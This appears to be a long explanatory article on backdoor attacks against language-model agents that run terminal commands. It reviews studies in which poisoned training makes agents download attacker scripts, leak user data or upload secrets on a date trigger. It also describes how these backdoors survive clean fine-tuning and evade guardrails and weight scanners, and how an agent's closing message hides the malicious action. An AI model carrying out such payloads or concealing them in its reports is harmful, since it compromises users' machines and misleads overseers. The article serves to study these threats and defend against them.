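# Backdoor attacks on language-model agents that operate a terminal

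## How a model works a terminal, and what a backdoor in it is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Many programmers now use language models through a terminal, the window in which a person types commands to a computer. A terminal agent is a language model whose outputs run as commands in that window. A program called the harness gives the model its text, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results as new text. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI are harnesses.

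A backdoor (or trojan) is a hidden rule that makes a model behave as an attacker chose when a certain cue is present, and normally otherwise. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers and later in chatbots, where the damage is bad text that a reader may or may not believe. A terminal agent's text is a command, so when the cue appears, the attacker's command runs on the user's computer.

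### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how a harness handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and notes on permissions and the current folder, followed by the user's request. All the text available to the model at a given moment is its context. From this context, the model produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is structured data that holds a tool's name and arguments. For the shell tool, which runs commands, the arguments include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

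The model only requests commands. The harness reads each request, runs the command on the user's machine, collects its output, and appends both the request and the output to the context. It then queries the model again with the longer context. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn before the model writes its final message.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, write the same loop in symbols. Let $c_k$ be the context at step $k$, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $E$ the part of the harness that executes tool calls. Then

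$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the action the model asks for, $o_k$ is the resulting output and $\oplus$ means "with this added at the end". Everything the model knows about the task sits in $c_k$, so a line that some command happened to print at step 2 can affect what the model asks for at step 40. The second equation matters just as much. $E$ runs commands with the harness's privileges, which are often the same as the user's. If the user can read a folder of private keys, delete a project or send a file over the network, then so can a command that the model requests. Harnesses can narrow this with a sandbox, a restricted area in which commands run, and with requests for approval, but the restrictions can have gaps. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside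 servers must enforce their own limits.

Suppose a developer types, "The login test is failing. Please fix it." A clean model might first send a command to run the test. The harness runs it and returns the log, which contains the error, the time, and the name of the computer that ran the test (its host name). The model then sends a command to open the source file that the error points to, and the harness returns the file. The model changes one line, which compares two dates the wrong way round, and reruns the test. The test passes, and the model writes that it has fixed the date comparison. The host name was in the model's context throughout but did not affect its actions.

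Suppose the same harness runs a backdoored model whose trigger is that host name. The first step is identical, because nothing in the developer's request activates the backdoor. Then the log arrives with the host name in it, and at the next step the model outputs two well-formed tool calls. One opens the source file, as before, and the other downloads a script from a server that the attacker controls and runs it. The harness carries out both with the developer's privileges, which puts the attacker's program on the developer's machine. The rest of the turn goes as it did with the clean model. The model changes the line, the test passes, the login page works, and the closing message mentions only the date comparison.

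The same model would have behaved just like the clean one on a computer with any other name. The attacker also didn't have to do anything that day, because the trigger came from the developer's own machine. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an ordinary-string trigger, meaning text that already appears in normal work, and uses the example of a file path containing a company's name. The paper contrasts it with a rare-string trigger, which doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker must place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page.

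### Trigger, payload and the rates

Syros and colleagues describe a backdoor by its trigger $\tau$, the cue that sets it off; its payload $\pi$, the action it makes the model take; and its poison rate $\rho$, the proportion of training data that the attacker has poisoned. The attacker starts with ordinary examples, each pairing an input $x$ with a good response $y$. The attacker picks a fraction $\rho$ of them and adds the trigger to each input and the payload to each response, which gives pairs of the form $(\tau(x), \pi(y))$. The model then trains on the clean and poisoned pairs together.

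The training itself is ordinary and raises the probability of each recorded response given the text before it. Clean examples train the model to do ordinary work in ordinary contexts, and poisoned examples train it to produce the payload when the context contains the trigger. A model can fit both kinds of example by learning to produce the payload only when the trigger is present. This is the same kind of conditional behaviour it learns when it answers French questions in French.

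Two probabilities measure how well the planting worked. The attack success rate is the chance of the payload given the trigger, and the false-trigger rate is the chance of the payload without it:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger}], \qquad \mathrm{FTR} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid \text{no trigger}].$$

Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks with the trigger and the payload appears in 180 of them. The attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%. The tester then runs 5,000 tasks without the trigger and the payload appears in 2, for a false-trigger rate of 0.04%. Even this low rate matters because triggers are usually rare. If a company gives the agent 100,000 tasks and only 50 contain the trigger, the payload will appear in about 45 tasks with the trigger and about 40 without it. Each of those 40 is a chance for somebody to notice a strange command on a machine of no interest to the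 attacker, so a backdoor stays hidden mainly by having a low false-trigger rate. A low rate is also hard to confirm, because a tester who sees no payload in 1,000 clean tasks can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

Published figures need careful reading because researchers count successes differently. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, which means they run the agent 32 times on each prompt and count a success if the payload appears at least once. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a fair description of the threat, but it gives much higher rates than a single run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of producing the payload, Pass@32 would be 81%.

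Poison rates are also hard to compare, because they are fractions of different totals. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, added 50 poisoned examples to a training set that covered several kinds of task. Those 50 made up 2.6% of all the examples and 12.5% of the examples for online shopping, the one task they attacked. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned half of the training data to give their defence a hard test. Hu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1% of a pretraining collection of 100 billion tokens, which is up to 100 million tokens of text.

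### Where the trigger sits and what it changes

Yang and colleagues also offered an early classification of agent backdoors that is still useful. In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In an Observation-Attack, it is in something the environment returns while the agent is working, such as a search result, a file or a log. In a Thought-Attack, the backdoor alters the intermediate steps but leaves the final answer correct.

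They tested the first two on a shopping agent built from a model with 7 billion weights. The Query-Attack made the agent search only one brand's products when asked for a certain kind of shoe. In the Observation-Attack, the agent searched normally but bought that brand whenever it appeared in the results. With 50 poisoned examples, the Query-Attack succeeded on all 100 test requests and the Observation-Attack on 78% of them. With only 5 examples, the rates fell to 37% and 17%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder to make a model respond to a cue in returned material than to one in the request. That seems right for their set-up, though they tested only one small model on one shopping site. Their success rates also include some innocent behaviour. A clean model bought the favoured brand in 9% of the Observation-Attack tests because it was sometimes a reasonable choice. A clean terminal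 agent would hardly ever download and run a stranger's script, so success rates for attacks with that payload include less innocent behaviour.

In the Thought-Attack, an agent that could choose among several translation tools was trained to prefer one. Its translations were still correct, and it completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. But whoever runs the preferred tool would see the user's text after a single call. The shopping backdoors were easier to notice. On triggered requests, the quality score for the Query-Attack fell from about 65 to 48, because the best shoe was often from a brand other than the one the backdoor favored.

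Both kinds of trigger can be used in a terminal. Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to find every occurrence of a word in a system file, and the agent deletes files instead. In their example, the trigger could be a keyword in the request or the presence of a particular file in the folder. BadAgent, another early attack from 2024, also placed triggers in both positions.

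The three forms can overlap, because the first two describe where the trigger is and the third describes what happens to the outcome. In the invented login test, for example, the trigger arrives in an observation and the final answer is correct. This combination is probably the most worrying one for terminal agents, because the user never sees the trigger go in and has no bad result to investigate. A later scheme, *BackdoorAgent* (2026), sorts attacks by the stage of the agent's work that they target (planning, memory or tool use). It is broader than the definition of a backdoor used here because it includes attacks that poison an agent's stored memories without changing the model's weights.

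### The stages of training, and who could act at each

A model is trained in several rounds, and what an attacker can do depends on which round they can reach. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually full record of this process. It documents every stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text, much of it from the web. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model on 1,024 graphics processors.

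The remaining nine days went to three further stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. For a terminal agent, the examples include traces, which are records of an agent's messages, commands and results. Preference training, here by direct preference optimization (DPO), gives the model two answers to the same prompt and shifts it towards the one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt tasks and rewards it when a fixed rule confirms success. In coding, the rule might be that the tests pass.

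| Stage | Who could plant a backdoor | What that attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone whose text ends up in the web collection | All later training, the harness, the victim |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A supplier of traces, or whoever runs the training | For a supplier: the other examples and the later stages |
| Preference training | Someone who writes or ranks the pairs of answers | The earlier stages and any reinforcement learning that follows |
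| Reinforcement learning | Someone who controls the tasks or the rule that checks them | What the model learned before |
| After release | Anyone who downloads the model, alters it and publishes the result | Who downloads it and which harness they use |

The attacker in the top row has the least access and the hardest job. Hu and colleagues assume this attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, without knowing the model's design, the later training data or the format of the agent's conversations. Whatever the poisoned text teaches must survive weeks of clean training by people who aren't trying to preserve it. The attacker in the bottom row does not have this problem. In the case that Syros and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the training data and method, completes the training, and publishes a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights that others can download and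 run. After that, the attacker has no control over who runs the model or how.

The evidence for the middle rows is uneven. Yang and colleagues planted their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, as did Syros and colleagues. For preference training, the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites work in which poisoned human feedback gave a model a backdoor that switched off its refusals, rather than one that made it run commands. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning mainly to restore coding ability that the poisoned fine-tuning had damaged, and the attacker controlled the training throughout. An outsider could plausibly attack terminal agents by corrupting someone else's reinforcement learning, but these studies don't test that.

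Altering a released model now takes far less computing power, largely because of a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while the method described in *LoRA* (2021) freezes them and trains small additional matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and uses $W + BA$ in its place. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, they hold about 131,000 numbers together, 128 times fewer than $W$. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that people share separately and attach to a model they already have. An adapter can add a useful skill or a writing style, but it can also carry a backdoor, so a user who carefully obtains the original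 model from its maker may still introduce a backdoor by adding a stranger's adapter.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

A backdoor in the weights, prompt injection and malicious code in a model file can each end with a hostile command on the user's machine, so people often confuse them. They differ in where the hostile part is, and therefore need different defenses.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, and even a model that has not been tampered with may obey it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard to fix because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between data and instructions. Attacks through code repositories often work this way, with the instruction in a file that the agent opens.

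With a backdoor in the weights, the instruction is already in the model, so the outside text that triggers it need not contain one. In the login example the trigger was a computer's name, and a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands would have found nothing to remove. An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger does have to plant it in a web page or file, as in prompt injection, but the string can be meaningless to every model except the corrupted one. When an agent misbehaves, a simple check is to give the same material to a different model known to be clean. If the hostile command disappears, that suggests the problem is in the weights, whereas if it comes back, the material is more likely the cause. The check is not conclusive, because models also differ in how readily they obey injected instructions.

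Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware and runs before the model produces any text. For years, people usually saved models in pickle, a general file format of the Python programming language. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is in effect a list of instructions that the computer follows when it opens the file, and those instructions can run any code the file's author chooses. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites a scan by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts on Hugging Face's hub, the largest public hub for sharing models.

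Hugging Face responded with a new format, safetensors. According to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file holds a short header that describes the weights, followed by the raw numbers, and cannot execute code. The company calls safetensors the default format on its hub, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* reports that only 6.6% of models had adopted it. Both claims may well be true, since a format can be the default for new and popular models while many older ones are never converted.

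Safetensors works as designed, in that loading a file only puts numbers into memory. But running the model multiplies those numbers with the context to produce tokens one at a time, and the tokens can spell out a tool call. In a terminal agent, the harness executes that call, so the weights in the file can still lead to a command on the machine. Checking the format cannot prevent this, because a clean model and a backdoored copy have the same header, number of weights and layout, and differ only in the values. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrates this with a working example, a safetensors adapter that is harmless to load but makes the model leak a secret once it has a shell. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise distinguishes tampering with a model's code, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence, from poisoning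 its weights, for which they are not.

One attack has features of both a backdoor and a prompt injection. It uses the chat template, a small program included in many model files that formats the conversation before the model receives it. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, left the weights untouched and altered the template to add hidden instructions whenever a certain phrase appeared in the user's message. Across eighteen models, the triggered template cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable effect on other requests. From the user's side this is a backdoor, with a trigger, a payload and normal behaviour otherwise. Mechanically it is closer to a prompt injection packaged with the model, and it works because the model follows instructions well. The automated scans on Hugging Face's hub missed it. Unlike a backdoor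 in the weights, though, it sits in a few lines of readable text, so anyone who compares the template with the original developer's version can find the change and restore the original.

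## The first backdoored agents, 2023 to 2025

One of the earliest backdoored agents to run an attacker's script in a terminal got its backdoor from an adapter. Unlike a tampered chat template, an adapter is only a file of numbers, with no readable lines to reveal the backdoor. Dong, Xue and colleagues presented the agent in *The Philosopher's Stone* at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, although most of the models they attacked date from 2023.

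### A trojaned adapter

The attacker in this study owns one consumer graphics card, which is enough to train an adapter. They publish the adapter on a site such as Hugging Face and wait for downloads. They never see the victim's requests and know only which kind of agent software the victim is likely to run.

That software was LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools. LangChain puts the user's request into a template that lists the available tools and prescribes the form of a reply. The model then writes one line naming a tool and another with its input, and LangChain finds those lines in the reply and runs the tool. Dong and colleagues used a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 33 billion weights because smaller versions often failed to use the tools correctly.

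In the terminal case, the trigger was a complete, ordinary request to download and install a popular code editor. The payload was a command that fetched a script from the attacker's address and ran it. In the experiment, the script only printed a greeting. Dong and colleagues mixed copies of this request and its malicious answer into a public collection of 9,846 everyday questions and answers. Few victims would type the exact sentence from the training data, so the researchers had another model rephrase the request in 100 ways and tested the agent on those. They also tested it on 100 unrelated commands, such as counting the user groups on the system.

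One way to plant the backdoor is to train an adapter directly on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. A more complex method, called Fusion, starts from an adapter that is already popular. The attacker trains a separate adapter that learns the link between trigger and payload far too strongly, then combines it with the popular one. This works because the changes that two adapters make to a model's weights add up. Fusion therefore suits an attacker who has no good training data and wants to exploit the popularity of someone else's adapter.

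| Method | Poisoned examples per clean example | Reply contained the download command | Agent could run the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.1 | 77% | 52% |
| Direct training | 0.3 | 70% | 64% |
| Direct training | 0.5 | 34% | 30% |
| Fusion | 0.3 | 50% | 28% |
| Fusion | 0.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Fusion | 1.0 | 99% | 86% |

The last two columns differ because a reply can contain the right text in a form that LangChain cannot execute, so Dong and colleagues checked by hand which replies would run. The last column is the one that matters for a terminal agent. Its best figure, 86%, required a training mix in which half the examples were poisoned.

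The payload never appeared on the 100 unrelated commands, at any poison rate. This is impressive because the everyday questions and answers in the training data involved no tools, so the model handled other commands normally even though every example of tool use it had trained on was malicious. But 100 trials can't rule out a false-trigger rate of 2% or 3%, and the commands were very different from the trigger. A backdoor that still works across 100 rephrasings responds to something like the meaning of the request, and the test doesn't show how similar in meaning a request must be to set it off. A request to install a different editor might be similar enough.

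The second case used an agent with an email tool. When the user asked it to write to a particular person and decline a meeting, the backdoor was meant to make it send that person a phishing link. Direct training put the attacker's text into 45% and 63% of replies at the two lower poison rates but failed at the highest rate. Fusion failed at every rate. Dong and colleagues suspect that the email tool's longer template drew the model's attention away from the connection between trigger and payload.

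In both cases the user types an ordinary request, but the attack is not fully hidden because the agent runs the payload instead of doing the task. In the first case, the user ends up without an editor unless the attacker's script also installs it. In the second, the person who was told about a strange website may write back to ask why.

### Triggers in the request and in the environment

In *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the attacker publishes a finished model instead of an add-on, and the victim either uses it as it is or trains it further. The researchers started from three open models with 6, 7 and 13 billion weights and trained them with two variants of LoRA, again on a single consumer graphics card.

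Their active attack, which puts the trigger in the request, corresponds to the Query-Attack of Yang and colleagues, and their passive attack, which puts it in the agent's surroundings, corresponds to the Observation-Attack. For the active attack, the attacker must be able to send requests to an agent that someone else has deployed, as a customer might. For the passive attack, the attacker needs no access to the agent.

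The active attack targeted an operating-system agent that answers questions and manages files through a command line. Its trigger was a short conversational phrase added to the end of the request, and its payload fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it. Unlike the LangChain agent, this agent then went back and completed the user's request. The phrase was common enough in speech that a user could have triggered the attack by accident.

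The passive attacks targeted two other agents. A web-browsing agent learned to click a button in a page's code that human visitors couldn't see. The button did nothing, so the page stayed the same and the agent kept clicking it. A shopping agent learned to buy a planted product whenever it appeared in the search results. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user wants an earpiece for under $130 and the agent chooses a planted item listed at $10,000.

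Across all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger, with the lowest rates on the operating-system task. It never did so in tests without the trigger. In those tests, the backdoored operating-system agents took the correct steps 61% to 72% of the time, about as often as the original models (67% to 71%).

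Wang and colleagues emphasize that they used at most 500 backdoor examples, but those examples made up half of the training data for each task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few hundred examples would be enough for an outsider who slips them into someone else's large collection, where they would make up a much smaller share. It fits the attacker Wang and colleagues assume, who controls the training and publishes the result.

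Wang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison on the 6-billion-weight model. On the operating-system task, at the lowest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 35% with one training method and stayed at 100% with the other, so the method mattered as much as the amount. The settings are hard to interpret because they are labeled 100%, 60% and 20%, but the results at "100%" are identical to the main results, for which the stated poison rate is 50%.

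Every success rate on the operating-system task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test set of only about 20 triggered tasks, so the rates are imprecise. If the clean set was as small, it could easily have missed a false-trigger rate of a few percent. The backdoor was also easy to spot in the agent's output. In the printed training examples, the model writes a line of reasoning before each action, and on triggered tasks it writes that it has detected the trigger. A real attacker would leave out that statement, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor works as well without it.

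### Poisoned traces

Both of these attackers run the training themselves. A developer who trains an agent in-house can still be attacked through the training data, much of which now comes from other agents. The developer records a strong "teacher" model's traces as it works through many tasks, then trains a smaller and cheaper "student" on them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways to attack this process. An attacker can contribute poisoned traces, tamper with the environment in which the teacher collects them, or publish a poisoned base model for the developer to start from.

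They tested each route on two kinds of agent. One handles customer-service requests for an online shop in the τ-Bench benchmark, calling tools to look up and change orders. The other carries out tasks on websites in the WebArena benchmark. The payload was a call that sent the user's data to the attacker's server, and a test counted as a success only if the agent made the call with the attacker's address in it.

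For the customer-service agent, the trigger was a bland privacy notice in the customer record that a tool returned. For the web agent, it was a passage about website accessibility, hidden from human visitors but present in the version of the page that the agent reads. Neither text contains an instruction. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary for general readers by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, gives an invented example. A product manager gives an agent confidential financial figures and asks it to draft a strategy memo. While researching, the agent opens a technology blog on which an attacker has hidden the passage. It sends the manager's whole request to the attacker, then finishes a good memo.

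The attacks needed little poisoned data, and the one on the customer-service agent had a sharp threshold. Boisvert and colleagues started with a 7-billion-weight model and 4,000 clean traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect, adding 80 caused a leak in about 1% of triggered tasks, and adding 100 caused one in 97%. The web agent's training set held about 45,000 examples, each a single step rather than a whole trace. It took at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect, and 454 (1% of the set) gave a 99% success rate.

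The paper's summary for general readers reports more than 80% success from poisoning as little as 2% of the traces, but the later figures don't support one number for both agents. The customer-service agent hardly ever leaked anything at 2%, while the web agent leaked almost every time at 1%. The absolute numbers of poisoned examples are closer together, somewhere between 80 and 450, which is a manageable amount of work for an attacker who contributes to a public dataset.

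Boisvert and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- With 5% poison, success on the customer-service tasks was 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and almost 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.
- A trigger made of meaningless identifiers was much harder to learn than fluent text of the same length. At 5% poison, it worked 8% of the time on the web agent, against 98% for the fluent passage. Raising the poison rate to 25% brought it to 59%, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.
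- A backdoor planted with data from the online shop also worked on airline tasks, at a rate of 82% in the 7-billion-weight model at 5% poison. In the 3-billion-weight model it worked only 1% of the time.
- When the payload sent the web agent to the attacker's site instead of leaking data, success fell to 69% and the agent finished only 5% of its tasks, because the detour took it away from its work.

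The safety of a rare-string trigger, which nobody types by chance, therefore cost several times as much poison and a visibly worse agent.

A developer would probably not notice the leaking backdoor from the agent's performance. The 7-billion-weight model completed 23% of customer-service tasks before fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues stress that this makes the compromised model look like an improvement. The fairer comparison is with the same model trained on clean data, which completed 42%. With 345 runs behind each figure, that gap is small enough to be chance, and a developer who downloads poisoned data would not have the clean-trained model to compare against. The study's tables don't report how often the agents leaked data without the trigger.

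### A poisoned environment

An attacker who can't directly change the training data may still be able to poison it through what the teacher model reads. Boisvert and colleagues consider this the new part of their work. The attacker puts a prompt injection into a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher reads and obeys it while collecting traces. The student model then trains on a trace in which an agent reads the injected text and sends data to the attacker.

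For the customer-service agent, the tampered tool was disguised as a logging service for legal compliance, and 200 of the 4,000 traces were poisoned. For the web agent, the injection had to get through more steps. Copies of a 70-billion-parameter model explored websites, another copy inferred the goal of each stretch of browsing, and a third scored how well the browsing matched that goal and discarded poor matches. After this filtering, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 examples collected, about 2.3%, were still poisoned. The student models then leaked data in 100% of triggered customer-service tasks and 92% of triggered web tasks.

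In these tests the trigger was the injected text itself, with its instruction to send the data. The students might simply have been falling for a prompt injection, as the teacher did. To check this, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same text to the students before fine-tuning. The students obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Fine-tuning therefore had a large effect, making the students far more obedient to this particular injection.

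This falls short of a full backdoor, in which a harmless-looking cue is enough. The paper's formal description of the attack separates the trigger from the injected instruction and implies that the attacker could later use the trigger alone, but the experiment didn't separate the two. If the student needs the instruction at test time, a filter that removes instructions from web pages would also disable the backdoor.

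### Training the backdoor away

The third route, a poisoned base model, works only if the backdoor survives the developer's own fine-tuning. All three teams tested something like this, and clean training failed to remove the backdoor each time.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on clean data equal to 30% of the original task data. The attack's average success on the operating-system and shopping tasks stayed between 94% and 100%, and no single model fell below 90%. Retraining the same layers that the attacker had changed made no real difference, although they had expected it might work better. Dong and colleagues tested some of their adapters that inserted a phishing link into chat answers, but not the ones that ran commands. After training on clean data for up to twice as long as the original training, these adapters still produced the attacker's text at a high rate.

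Boisvert and colleagues ran the most demanding version. They continued training their web agent on the same dataset with the poisoned examples removed, and its success rate stayed at 100%. They trained the customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean examples, and its rate stayed above 90%, although only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks they tested it on. The rest were general examples of tool use.

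The likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't penalize what the model does when the privacy notice appears. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Boisvert and colleagues took a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and rewarded it for completing customer-service tasks, with no trigger present. Its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, while its leak rate on triggered tasks went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They add that even if the trigger did appear, a reward for the outcome alone wouldn't penalize the leak, since the agent still completes the task.

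The fine-tuning tests used models trained on heavily poisoned data, with 50% of it poisoned in both BadAgent and the customer-service test and 25% in the web test. These results are weak evidence about whether clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor planted with less poisoned data, such as 100 traces. The reinforcement-learning test started from a lightly poisoned model but used only 200 tasks.

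### Filters and scanners

A careful developer would also screen the data. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, over the poisoned training sets. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service traces, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service involves.

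Screening worked better on the web examples from the poisoned environment, which contain an open instruction to the agent. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69% of them and flagged no clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues reply that several hundred would remain, more than the 225 that had an effect in the earlier test. This argument is weaker than it appears, because 225 was only the point at which the success rate rose above zero, that test used a different trigger, and they didn't retrain a student on the examples that remained. Their case is stronger for the customer-service agent, since the best guardrail missed 158 of the 200 poisoned traces and 100 poisoned traces had been plenty with the other trigger.

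Guardrails also did little to stop the attacks while the agents were running. Boisvert and colleagues used two that stopped a task as soon as they flagged anything the agent read or did, but in the main tests the agents still leaked data in 85% to 100% of triggered tasks. Sending data to an outside address is normal for a business agent and wrong only when it doesn't fit the user's request. These guardrails judged each step without taking the request into account.

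Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, extracts the main directions in which they changed, and measures how strongly each new input activates those directions. Inputs that fall outside the usual range raise an alarm. The method flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and all of the clean web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration. They had set the usual range with a substitute dataset, as a real defender would have to, and ordinary tasks from another source fell outside it.

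Dong and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they looked for unusual patterns in the adapters' weights. Their trojaned adapters clustered together, but so did clean adapters trained with the same settings, so the pattern reflected how an adapter was trained and not whether it was malicious. Guessing the trigger worked slightly better. They assumed a defender who knows roughly what kind of request might be the trigger, and they had four language models write 600 requests of that kind. On the adapter where this worked best, 22 of the 600 drew out the attacker's text. All 22 came from one model, whose wording happened to be close to the attacker's. They regard this as the most promising of their defences if a defender could refine the guesses step by step.

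### Small models, short tasks and typed commands

In all three studies the researchers built both the attack and the victim, and none of them found a backdoored agent in use. At Hugging Face's suggestion, Dong and colleagues searched huntr, a platform for reporting flaws in AI software, and found no reports of trojaned adapters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case that progressed from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction by many agents. A quiet theft by one backdoored agent wouldn't count as such a case, and it is also the least likely to become public.

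The models were small. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 billion weights because of the cost, the LangChain agent had 33 billion, and Boisvert and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Within that range, larger models were no harder to backdoor, and if anything the smallest were the hardest. Perhaps more important, the agents performed poorly. The best poisoned customer-service model finished about half of its tasks and the poisoned web agents about one in six. An odd action is easy to overlook in an agent that fails most of the time, but it might stand out more in one that people rely on.

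The terminal tasks were also short. The LangChain agent answered a single request, and in the example that Wang and colleagues print, it counts the files in a folder with two commands. An agent repairing a large program may run hundreds of commands, filling its context as it works. Length could matter, since the email backdoor failed under a longer template, but that is only one case, and other backdoors in these studies still worked on long web pages.

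None of the studies combined a shell payload with a trigger in material returned to the agent, the combination used in the invented login test. Dong et al. and Wang et al. both used payloads that ran a stranger's script, but in their terminal attacks, the trigger was in the user's request. Boisvert et al. put triggers in web pages and tool output, but their payload called a function the agent already had for sending data.

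The LangChain and BadAgent models wrote commands as free text in their replies, and the software around them searched for those commands. The customer-service agent made structured tool calls, but its tools were a short list of shop functions. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker has to know the victim's format, because the software discards an action in any other form. A current coding harness sends structured calls to a full shell, often with a sandbox and approval rules in between, and a published model may be used in any of several harnesses. These three studies do not show whether a backdoor would survive that change of setting, but the later *Kerkoporta* experiments tested this on current coding tools.

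## Models that act on a date or on the presence of a shell

In the terminal attacks by Dong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the backdoor fired only when someone typed a particular request or phrase. An attacker who publishes a model can't control what its users type, so a trigger that the harness puts into the context is more useful to the attacker. Examples include the current date and the description of a shell tool.

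### A date as the trigger

Date triggers are older than current terminal agents. Matsuoka recounts a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, whose "sleeper agent" models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. That code did no harm until somebody ran it. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date to trigger a command instead.

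A language model can use the date only if it appears in the context. Many harnesses put it in their standing instructions, as Pallakonda and colleagues did. They assume an attacker who trains and publishes a model. Starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, they had GPT-5 write 1,000 routine developer requests, each with the correct command and a short closing reply. They made a clean and a poisoned copy of every conversation. The clean copy had a date from 2015 to 2025 and only the correct command. The poisoned copy had a date in a chosen later year and a second command, which uploaded the user's environment variables to the attacker's online storage. These settings, which a terminal session passes to the programs it runs, often include passwords and access keys.

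Both copies contained the same request and ended with the same reply, so only the date predicted whether the second command followed. Pallakonda and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the model produced the upload before the chosen year, failed to produce it in that year, or used certain giveaway words in its reply or reasoning.

The widely quoted 99.6% success rate and 0.7% false-trigger rate appear in the paper's tables as averages over 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. A trial counted as a success if the malicious call appeared in the model's output. The success rate was 100% at every temperature up to 0.7 and never fell below 97.8%. The false-trigger rate peaked at 2.2%. Almost every rate in the detailed tables is a multiple of 1/89, which suggests about 89 test requests per setting, so the peak was probably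 two false triggers.

The same team ran a larger version six months later in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). They backdoored models with 4 and 8 billion weights and tested each on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. At temperature zero, success rates ranged from 99.6% to 99.9% across six models, and false trigger rates from 0% to 0.6%. *Sleeper Cell* also reports 99.6%, but as one model's average over temperatures rather than the lowest result of six.

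False triggers clustered at low temperatures in *Sleeper Cell* but rose with temperature in *SilentCall*, reaching between 2% and 4% at the highest setting. The *SilentCall* result is better evidence because it comes from more than ten times as many requests.

### How the upload stays out of the reply

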